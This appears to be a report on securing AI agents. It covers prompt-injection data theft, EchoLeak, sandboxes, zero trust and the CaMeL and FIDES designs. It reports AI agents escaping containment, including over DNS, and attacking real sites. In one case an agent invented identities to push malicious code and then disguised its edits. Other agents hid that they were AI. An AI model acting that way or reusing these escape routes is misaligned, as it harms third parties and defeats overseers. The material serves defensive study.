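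| Step | What the agent does | What a filter on the final answer can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the employee's request | Nothing |
| 2 | Reads the emails, including the hidden instructions | Nothing |
| 3 | Opens a private file with the price the company plans to bid for a contract | Nothing |
| 4 | Sends a web request that carries the price to the stranger's server | Nothing |
| 5 | Writes an accurate summary of the emails | The summary |

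The theft is complete at step 4. The filter correctly passes the summary at step 5, so a more accurate classifier would pass it too.

A filter that reads the whole exchange has more information, but it also needs to check where the agent sends data. Fable 5's classifiers look for subjects such as cyberattacks and biology, and a contract price belongs to neither. The price isn't harmful in itself, and the employee may well be entitled to see it, so it becomes a leak only because of where the agent sends it.

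Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that can access private data, read text from untrusted people and send data out. An AI office assistant is useful largely because it can do all three.

Asking the employee to approve each action helps only if the employee can see what the action is. Brauchler gives the example of an agent that asks its user to approve a friend request when the pending action is a money transfer. The software that runs the tools has to display the real action, because the model's description may be wrong.

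### The confused deputy

The stranger in the example has no access to the company's files, but the agent has access and uses it on the stranger's behalf. Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy.

Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A computer company let customers use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in the directory where it kept its usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging notes. One customer entered the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

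In January 2025 the security firm Aim reported a flaw of this kind to Microsoft and called it EchoLeak. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. According to Cybersecurity Dive, an attacker could have stolen sensitive data by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything. TechRadar reports in *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* that the attack got past Microsoft's existing defences against prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May.

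The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives EchoLeak's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that criminals exploited it. Aim has a commercial interest in such findings, but Microsoft confirmed this one in its own advisory. EchoLeak shows that one determined team could defeat a filter built to stop such attacks, but not how often the filter stopped other attempts.

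Many security specialists compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on websites. Programs use SQL to give commands to a database. A website is vulnerable if it builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, because the visitor can then type text that the database runs as a command. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the database a command containing a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command.

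In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the NCSC, Britain's cyber agency, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this comparison is dangerous because prompt injection has no such remedy. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next one. It does not reserve one part of the sequence for commands and another for data. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to prioritize its developer's instructions, but the model may still follow instructions in the email. Blocking known phrases does little, since an attacker can keep rewording the instructions.

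A programmer could have repaired Hardy's compiler by making it check the customer's permissions before writing to a file. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks no repair can remove the risk completely. He advises developers to limit what an attack can achieve, mainly with fixed rules on what the system may do. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

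His argument explains why current models offer no guarantee against injected instructions. It doesn't show that attacks usually work, and a model could become very good at ignoring such instructions without a firm boundary between commands and data. But emails cost almost nothing to send, and if one injection in a thousand succeeded, an attacker who sent 10,000 could expect about ten successes.

SQL injection became a widespread problem because developers built databases into much of the web before they dealt with it. David C says that the attacks peaked around 2010 and that safer methods became standard only after a decade of breaches. He fears that companies are now building language models into their software in the same way.

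### An evaluation with the filters off

An agent can also do harm that no outsider asked for. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

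| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine runs out of 43 is about a fifth, but this isn't a reliable failure rate for Mythos 5, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent and the runs influenced one another. That agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

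In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The agents were trying to complete the task AISI had given them. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt implied that the task had no solution within its intended limits, which may have pushed them towards other methods. But agents also went beyond those limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI hadn't told them to leave real people alone because that instruction had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

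AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which it does to measure everything a model can do. It had also allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and it had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation. No agent broke out of its test environment, and there were no filters running that could have failed. AISI points out that the public doesn't get models in this configuration. However, Anthropic's cybersecurity partners do use Mythos 5 without the cyber filters.

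The incident doesn't show that the filters would have prevented the harm either. They would probably have stopped many of the runs early, because the assigned task was a break-in. But a classifier that flags every break-in doesn't distinguish a simulated target from a real one, and an agent can send the same command to either with only the address changed. The messages to the maintainer would have posed a different problem, since programmers often urge each other to accept code.

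On July 28, network monitoring alerted AISI's security team to data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on July 25, so it had gone on for up to three days.

Other testers had left their networks open by mistake. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* describes an evaluation at the security firm Irregular in which a wrong setting gave OpenAI's models access to the public internet, and the models attacked a real website as though it were part of the exercise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after somebody accidentally gave them an internet connection. Firewall administrators know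 this problem well, since a firewall may not protect a network if its rules differ from what its owner thinks they are.

### A firewall around the agent

Developers commonly run an agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of their systems. They can also add egress filtering. In the email example, a rule that let the agent contact only a short list of approved addresses would have blocked the request to the stranger's server at step 4. The rule doesn't depend on recognising the injection or understanding the price, so it would work even after the model had been fooled.

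This arrangement brings back the firewall as an inner layer around one agent or task. It resembles Bellovin's proposal to protect every machine separately, and it limits lateral movement if an agent takes over the machine it runs on.

A list of allowed addresses is harder to write for an agent that does varied work. AISI's agents needed to download tools, and GitHub hosts many such tools, but it is also where the agent submitted its malicious code. A list that allowed GitHub would have allowed that submission too. The administrator would need a finer rule, such as one that allowed downloads but not posts. Since the incident, AISI has been adding finer network controls to its simulated networks and now requires a reason for granting internet access.

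OpenAI has had more trouble with containment than any other developer that has reported on it. During tests in July, models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models compromised parts of its research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents got out and hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

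OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. In August it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes stronger sandboxes and new network controls. The company designed these so that breaking into one program would not be enough to reach the internet.

On September 20, about a month later, another agent reached the internet during an information-search task, though it was not supposed to have access. Kahn reports that the agent sent questions to a public chatbot through a DNS server it could reach, much as intruders use DNS to get stolen data past a firewall. OpenAI attributed the incident to a gap in its network restrictions.

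According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which summarizes the company's November account. If a model reaches the internet anyway, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work.

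OpenAI also has teams of its own models try to break out, so that engineers can find weaknesses first. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that these teams escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine whatever runs on them). They also found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

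The halt system connects every research job that runs a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* says it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If it had worked that way in September, with detection still taking 15 minutes, the model would have been online for less than 16 minutes instead of about two hours and 45 minutes.

Control Room also stops the models' output if Control Room itself fails. Engineers call this failing closed, and a firewall does the same if it blocks all traffic when it fails. The drawback is that a fault in the safety system can interrupt harmless research.

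OpenAI does not claim that its sandboxes are impossible to breach, and the September escape is good evidence that they can be breached. We can't infer from these incidents how often the agents that customers use would behave this way, because models in development may not have finished their safety training. Complete isolation is also much easier during research than after a model has passed OpenAI's review, when employees use it with access to the internet and company systems. Without that access, an agent couldn't do much of their work.

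### Filters on tool calls

A company can filter an agent's actions as well as its final answer. To use a tool, an agent writes a tool call, a short instruction that names the tool and supplies details such as a recipient or a web address. A filter can examine this text before the software carries it out. Fixed rules can check the address, and a classifier can judge the rest.

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 suggest that filters can follow an agent's work when its user is trying to do harm. The cyber filter, for example, caught nearly every attempt to write browser exploits. But the whole purpose of those tasks was forbidden, whereas in the email example the user's purpose is innocent and only one of several actions is wrong. A high score on those tests is therefore little evidence that a filter would catch a single wrong action in an innocent task.

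OpenAI's monitoring examines tool calls more directly. OpenAI describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. The investigators check the agent's tool actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI does not give a catch rate.

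The September incident is one case in favour of monitoring, since the monitors noticed the breach quickly, but the agent had already reached the internet by then. Under the August procedure, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. An hour may be soon enough to interrupt a long attack on another company's network, but it is far too late to stop a single web request that carries a price or a password, so a filter has to check the request before it is sent.

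Blocking calls before they run makes false positives more disruptive, because one task can involve hundreds of calls. Anthropic's January filter refused about 0.05% of traffic. If a filter wrongly blocked that share of harmless calls and its errors were independent, a harmless task with 200 calls would have a 9.5% chance of at least one interruption. If it wrongly blocked 1%, the chance would be about 87%. An agent may recover from a blocked call by trying another way, but allowing this also gives a misdirected agent more attempts to get past the filter.

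A filter on tool calls also has to determine whose instructions a call follows. Sending the contract price to an outside address is theft if the instruction came from the stranger's email, but ordinary business if it came from the employee. A filter that compares each call with the employee's request could flag this one, because summarising emails doesn't require sending anyone a price. The comparison would be much less useful if the employee had asked the agent to handle any requests in the emails.

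The filter may also be vulnerable to the injection. Brauchler warns that a watchdog model, which checks another model's work, can be manipulated by malicious instructions in the material it reads. A fixed rule that allows messages only to approved addresses isn't vulnerable in this way, but it doesn't check what those messages contain.

Records of tool calls can reveal an attack that a filter doesn't block. David C recommends logging the calls because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, and the failed ones may give an early warning. This works best when the attacker has to experiment on the victim's system. An attacker who can buy the same assistant can practise on their own account, and the victim's logs will then contain only the final attempt.

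## Checking every request instead of guarding one gate

Zero trust replaces one decision at the edge of the network with many smaller ones, each about a particular person, device and resource. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, the NIST publication that defined the design for the US government, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) compare the older arrangement to an airport, where passengers pass one security check and then mix freely at the boarding gates, all counted as trusted. A checkpoint can't enforce anything beyond its own location, so zero trust moves the checks as close as possible to the resources they protect.

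### One employee and one database

Suppose an employee wants to open the personnel database from a company laptop. In NIST's scheme, a policy engine decides whether to allow this, a policy administrator carries out the decision, and an enforcement point opens or closes the connection. On company laptops, the enforcement point can have two halves, a program on the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database. The request then goes through these steps:

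1. The program on the laptop sends the request to the policy administrator, which forwards it to the policy engine.
2. The policy engine checks the employee's identity, how they logged in and what access the company has given them.
3. It checks the state of the laptop, such as whether the operating system has its latest updates.
4. It compares all this with the database's own requirements, which might include a second proof of identity or a ban on connections from abroad. It also takes account of current warnings about attacks.
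5. If it approves, the administrator gives the laptop and the gateway what they need to connect, such as an encryption key for this session.
6. The administrator closes the connection when the work is finished, or earlier if the session times out or a security alarm goes off.

The approval covers only the personnel database. If the employee then tries to open the accounts system, the policy engine must make a new decision. The company can also require another check during a session, for example after a set time or when the employee behaves unusually.

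Companies have to choose how often to check, because constant checks slow people down. Rose and colleagues accept that for some transactions, having evaluated the employee "sometime recently" may be enough. Google set a stricter rule for BeyondCorp, its zero trust programme. According to Tishbi and colleagues, one of its core principles is that the system must authenticate and authorise every request.

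An intruder who takes over the laptop can still do whatever the employee is allowed to do from it, as long as the laptop passes the checks. But the intruder can't use it to reach hundreds of other machines merely because they are on the same network. The policy engine becomes a more attractive target, since anyone who controls it can approve their own requests.

### Google's access tiers

Google first gave a digital certificate to every device it trusted. This was simple, but a device with a one-year certificate could go a year without being evaluated again, and Google could respond to a problem only by revoking the certificate, which cut off all access. Google therefore began using the certificate only to identify the device, and a separate system now determines how much to trust it.

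Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp: Design to Deployment at Google*, describe that system. Every application has a minimum trust tier, and a program called the Trust Inferer assigns each device the highest tier it qualifies for. A device can use an application if its tier is at least as high as the application's minimum. Their examples show how access shrinks as a device's condition gets worse:

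| State of the device | What it may reach |
|---|---|
| Encrypted, fully updated, with consistent records and working management software | Can qualify for a high tier |
| Missing some less important updates | Some business applications but not others |
| Missing a critical update, or infected according to its antivirus program | Only the services that can repair it |
| Known to be lost or stolen | Nothing |

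To make these decisions, Google collected about three million updates a day from more than 15 sources. Its gateways could usually enforce a change in less than a second. When researchers found the Stagefright flaws in Android phones, Google blocked devices that might be vulnerable before they requested access.

Google started with four tiers and cut them to three (untrusted, basic access and highly privileged access) because employees couldn't work out which tier they needed, even though more tiers would allow finer control. An employee who wants more control over a laptop can choose a lower tier and give up access to sensitive systems.

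The checks also depend on accurate records. Typing errors and swapped parts sometimes caused working devices to lose access, and a faulty rule could cut off many good devices at once. Google therefore monitors how many devices a new rule would affect before enforcing it. It also gives employees warnings, grace periods and instructions for fixing problems themselves.

### Deciding by who asks

Output filters already check every exchange, unlike perimeter security, which checks once and trusts from then on. But filters usually lack the information in step 2. A classifier can't determine whether a question about a software flaw comes from the engineer responsible for fixing it. A trusted access programme supplies some of that information by vetting users in advance.

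Such programmes are most useful where legitimate and harmful work require the same skill. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The company pointed out that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

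When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it planned a programme that more cybersecurity organisations could apply to, alongside the small one for biology researchers. The announcement describes the kinds of applicants Anthropic wanted, but not what evidence they would need to provide. By November, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's announcement of that model.

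OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals can join by verifying their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. OpenAI also restricts users it has flagged, so a user's access can fall as well as rise, as a laptop's tier can at Google.

Revoking access is technically easy because the model and its filters run on the provider's computers. When Anthropic cut off the South Korean company that worried US officials, it did not have to recover anything. But the user keeps every answer already received, just as a dismissed employee may keep copied files. Revocation works best when access belongs to an individual. If a hundred employees share one organisation's exemption, the provider may have to either tolerate a suspicious one or cut off all hundred. Rose and colleagues advise companies to assign privileges to individuals, not simply to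 everyone in a role.

The comparison with zero trust is weakest at step 3, because software can check whether a laptop's disk is encrypted but not what a researcher intends to do with an answer. A provider can verify a name, an employer and perhaps a licence, and then watch for behaviour that doesn't fit. These checks stop people with no plausible reason for access more reliably than they stop insiders.

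NIST's tenets don't cover anonymous members of the public, because an organisation can't impose its internal policies on them. Rose and colleagues think some tenets could apply to people with a special relationship to the organisation, such as registered customers. Trusted access creates this kind of relationship with a few users, but AI providers still rely on the filter for everyone else.

The same idea has spread to specialised biological software. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on how risky a tool is, criteria for who counts as a legitimate user, and ways to verify those users. NTI adds that managed access gives a developer a basis for overseeing how people use the tool.

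Identity checks face a new problem when the user is an AI agent, which may hide that it is one. In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards meant to stop AI agents from operating biological tools for non-experts. The safeguards were ineffective, largely because several leading models concealed or misrepresented that they were AI systems.

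### Rebuilding a restricted tool

Developers who control access to a biological tool often still publish a paper about it. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that if an agent can reconstruct a private tool from public information, people who fail the developer's checks can build their own.

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this for AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The researchers gave four coding agents the training data for a tool and either the abstract or the full text of the paper that described it. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access. The researchers compared the agent's tool with the original on one measure. Each agent made three attempts at each tool with each version of the paper, for a total of 72 attempts.

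Only one of the three tools was private, a molecule-design program that the researchers don't name. The others are well-known public tools. ProteinMPNN proposes a sequence of building blocks for a protein of a given shape, and RFdiffusion3 generates new protein structures. The table gives the average score with the full paper, where 100% means the agent's tool did as well as the original.

| | Private molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
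|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by copying known structures |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |
| Average cost of an attempt | $12.73 | $19.22 | $31.24 |

The scores for the private tool are less alarming than they sound. They measure how many of the generated molecules are chemically valid, not whether a molecule would do anything useful or harmful in the body. The original tool already scored so high on this measure that there was little room to improve. The agents also knew which measure to aim for, so a score above 100% doesn't mean they built a better tool.

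No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a lookup table of known proteins instead of a tool that generates new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% in its best attempt, but almost none of its structures contained beta sheets, a common element that appeared in 98 of the original tool's 100 structures. Time may have been part of the problem. When the researchers ran the original training code for 12 hours on the same kind of processor, the result scored 0%.

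Withholding the full paper made little difference. On ProteinMPNN, the four agents averaged 92.2% with the full paper and 84.5% with only the abstract. On the private tool, they did slightly better without the paper. The agents may have remembered some details from training, since an automated check found signs of this in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts. It found them in only three of the 24 attempts on the private tool, so memory is a less likely explanation there.

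The study weakens the case for controlling access to a simple tool by keeping its code private. It has much less bearing on restricting a model like Mythos, which nobody could train in 12 hours on one processor. The agents also received ready-to-use training data, so keeping that data private may protect a tool better than withholding only the code. Muthupandiyan and colleagues call for more research on controlling data.

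The researchers also tried to test Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. That refusal offers limited protection while other capable agents, including open-weight ones, will do the same work for a few dozen dollars. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black note in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that specialists used to treat chatbots and biological tools as separate risks. Chatbots made knowledge more accessible to novices, while biological tools extended what experts could do. An agent that can build or modify the tools connects the two risks.

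### Deciding by what an action may touch

Identity checks don't help when the user is honest but a stranger's email has misled the agent. The equivalent of zero trust in this case is to limit what each action can access. An agent often has all of its user's permissions throughout a task, even if the task needs only a few. Under least privilege, an agent that summarises emails would not be allowed to open the bid file or contact an outside server.

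CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and other institutions, works out these limits separately for each task. It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" proposal, which divides the agent's work between two models. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads the emails and other untrusted material but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan.

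If the employee asks for a summary of the morning's emails, the plan is to fetch the emails, have the quarantined model summarise them and show the result. A hidden instruction to open the bid file can't change these steps, because the privileged model finished the plan without reading the emails. The stranger can still corrupt the summary, but can't add a step that steals the file.

This separation isn't enough if a step in the plan uses information from an untrusted source. Suppose the employee asks the agent to send the bid to a business partner at the address given in the partner's latest email. The plan is right, but a forged email could supply the wrong address. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL's interpreter deals with this by tagging every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks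 the tags against a policy.

| Step in the plan | Who does it | Tags on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the partner's email | Interpreter | From outside the company |
| Find the address in it | Quarantined model | From outside the company |
| Open the bid | Interpreter | From company files; only the bid team may read it |
| Send the bid to the address | Interpreter, after checking the policy | None, because the policy forbids the step |

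The policy in this example blocks the email because the address came from outside and its owner isn't on the list of people who may read the bid. The interpreter can apply this rule without detecting an attack or analysing the bid. This addresses the confused deputy problem, since the agent's own permission to send email is no longer enough for the email to go out. But the policy would also block the real partner's address until somebody approved it.

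Debenedetti and colleagues measured this loss of usefulness on AgentDojo, a set of realistic office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections hidden in the material. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, while an undefended agent completed 84%. The company therefore gives up about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's injection attacks.

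*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) cites AgentDojo results in which CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences, including limiting the agent to the tools it seems to need, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. The last two still rely on the model to ignore instructions in the untrusted text. Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL, but the paper predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

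CaMeL can also allow one email and block another depending on where the contents came from, which a sandbox with a list of allowed connections can't do. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email at all, an injected instruction can still make the agent send secrets in a plausible message.

However, someone has to write the policies, and a benchmark can't show whether a company's own policies will be right. CaMeL also works badly for a request such as "deal with whatever these emails ask for", because the plan depends on the content of the emails, which the privileged model doesn't see. And CaMeL treats the user's instructions as trusted, even when a criminal asks it to attack a server, so it can't replace a filter that looks for misuse by customers.

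### Following information through the task

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents a related design called FIDES. FIDES also labels data and checks the labels before the agent acts, and it can hide selected information from the planning model. On AgentDojo, it performed a wide range of tasks securely with what the paper calls a modest loss in utility.

FIDES deliberately leaves some ways for information to leak. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), it doesn't track how secrets affect the agent's next step. Suppose an agent emails a supplier "please call us" only if the bid is above $1 million. The message contains no part of the bid, but a supplier who knows the rule can tell from the email that the bid is above $1 million. This is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973.

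FIDES also has an option that lets answers with few possible values, such as yes or no, pass a policy check because each can have only limited influence. The designers kept this option off in their own tests. One yes or no is usually harmless, but the earlier example of the 16,000 replies shows the risk of letting an attacker collect them without limit.

CaMeL checks the policy when the agent is about to use a tool, which can be late in a long task. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan lacks an approval step, CaMeL may detect this only after hours of analysis. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before the agent uses any tool.

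It does this by turning the plan into a map of every state the task could pass through, including both branches of each "if". A standard program called a model checker then searches the map for violations. One of the rules it can check is

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every point on every possible path", and "tainted" means that a value depends on an untrusted source. The rule therefore forbids the plan from ever sending money when the recipient or the amount depends on an untrusted source. If the model checker finds a path that breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes the path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan.

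The map assumes that loops could repeat any number of times. This can make CaMeLoT reject a safe plan, but it avoids missing a violation that occurs only after several repetitions. CaMeLoT can also have a language model translate written requirements into formal rules. People still need to review these rules, because the checker could approve a plan under a mistranslated one. CaMeL's usual checks continue while the plan runs, because some facts, such as the recipient of a message, may not be known earlier.

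These designs become harder to apply when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* considers an attacker who hides instructions in a database that one agent reads. That agent's answer can then carry the injection to a second agent. The second agent shouldn't trust the answer just because it came from another agent in the system, just as a server shouldn't trust a laptop because it's in the office.

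### Knowledge without separate rooms

All these controls work only when resources are separate from one another. A company can let a payroll clerk see salaries but not medical notes because it stores them in different places. An agent's files, mailboxes and bank accounts are also separate, and each has a name that a policy can refer to exactly.

A model's knowledge of vaccines and dangerous viruses is in the same weights, so a provider can't put a gateway between them. It can only divide requests by subject, using a classifier to decide where each one belongs. Even if the provider verifies a user's identity exactly, the classifier only estimates whether a request falls within a restricted subject.

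Trusted access doesn't make the filter stronger against people outside the programme. If a jailbreak makes a request about viruses look like one about cooking, the provider never checks whether the user is an approved biologist. Trusted access helps mainly indirectly, by giving approved users another way to do their work, so the provider can keep a strict filter for everyone else while blocking less legitimate work.

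A provider can still separate whole models. When Fable 5's filter passes a biology question to Opus 4.8, the user gets reduced access instead of none, like an employee whose laptop has dropped a tier. A provider can also keep a sensitive database or design program outside the model and require separate permission to use it. But a service that only answers questions has few other parts to separate. CaMeL can stop an agent from sending a file to the wrong person, but it doesn't restrict what the model can explain to its user.

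### Objections to checking people

Under NIST's zero trust tenets, a company should collect as much information as possible about its devices, network traffic and access requests. Employees may accept this on a work laptop, but people also ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. If a provider verifies legal names and keeps conversations, a leak or a court order could connect those questions to the people who asked them. The provider could instead accept a certificate from a professional body that proves someone is a qualified researcher without revealing who they are. But it would then have trouble linking that person's requests to detect an attack split across several of them. A fixed pseudonym in the certificate would make the requests linkable, but it would also let the provider build up a record of the person again.

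Vetting also favours people whose credentials are easy to verify. A large hospital or security company can prove what it does more easily than a student, a volunteer who maintains open-source software or a small firm abroad. At Google, an employee who loses access can usually get it back by installing an update, but an applicant who lacks a well-known employer has no such quick fix. Turning these applicants away can also make everyone less secure, because attackers look for weaknesses in small organisations too, and they can use open-weight models without applying for access.

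The programmes also give providers considerable power. A company that adopts zero trust mostly controls access to its own systems and data, whereas a leading AI provider decides which outside scientists and security specialists may use capabilities that few other companies can offer. Some of those applicants may be its competitors or critics. Anthropic has said that it consults the US government as it expands access to Mythos, so a foreign applicant may depend on officials' judgment as well as the company's.

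Giving everyone access to the models, or no one, would remove this power, but both options have obvious drawbacks. A provider could limit the risk of abuse by publishing its criteria, giving reasons for refusals and letting someone outside the company hear appeals. Deciding how much to explain is harder. Google tells employees exactly which failed check blocked their access so that they can fix the problem, but an AI provider that did the same would show dishonest applicants what to fake.

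## Removing dangerous abilities and catching what gets through

Checks on users and actions don't change what the model can do. A developer can also make the model less able or less willing to help with harmful tasks, so that less harm can result if the filter fails. Some attacks will still succeed, so the developer also needs a way to find them and limit the damage.

### What each method changes in the model

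Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents. The developer then trains it further, on much less material, to answer questions and follow instructions.

Refusal training belongs to this later stage. The developer rewards the model for declining dangerous requests, often using human ratings. This changes how the model responds but leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so a jailbreak can still bring it out.

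Unlearning tries to remove knowledge the model already has. One method, circuit breaking, changes the model's internal activations. If a stands for the activations that a harmful passage used to produce and a′ for the new ones, the training pushes

a · a′

towards zero, which makes the new activations as unrelated to the old ones as possible. It also keeps the activations for harmless text close to what they were.

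Anyone who has the weights can usually undo refusal training and unlearning by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on examples they choose. A few hundred steps are often enough. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking. Those articles didn't teach the dangerous knowledge, so it must still have been in the weights.

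Pretraining data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before training begins, which leaves much less for a jailbreak to extract. A developer who later wants a stricter filter has to train a new model.

### Keeping knowledge out of a language model

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They first searched the training documents for terms typical of research on dangerous pathogens. More than nine in ten documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and stayed in the training data. The strict filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the last phase of training, a milder version passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept nearly half of them. As in Anthropic's output filter, a first check that needed little computing cleared most of the material before the classifier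 ran, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers tested the models on biology questions that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. They showed no loss of general knowledge.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with circuit breaking alone.

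That is still cheap to overcome. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that somebody who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing this filter would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable documents. The documents may be harder to get. The research collection that O'Brien and colleagues used, including its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. People with that expertise also need the model's help less.

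Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. The filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. An agent that can search the web can find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could do the same search without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is less convincing if the agent can also combine and interpret what it finds.

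Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can learn from almost any text to be offensive or to comply with harmful requests.

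Anthropic's own experiment had a more modest result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and gave the model multiple-choice questions on the subject. Its score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

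of what the model could do beyond guessing. The unfiltered model scored so little above chance that the test says little about what filtering would do to a much more capable one. The filter caused no significant loss on general tests, but when the researchers made it too aggressive, the main loss was in harmless chemistry and biology.

### Filtered protein models

Developers of biological tools often release the weights, so they can't rely on an output filter, and several have removed viral data from their training sets instead. Maiwald and colleagues, many of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well this works on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

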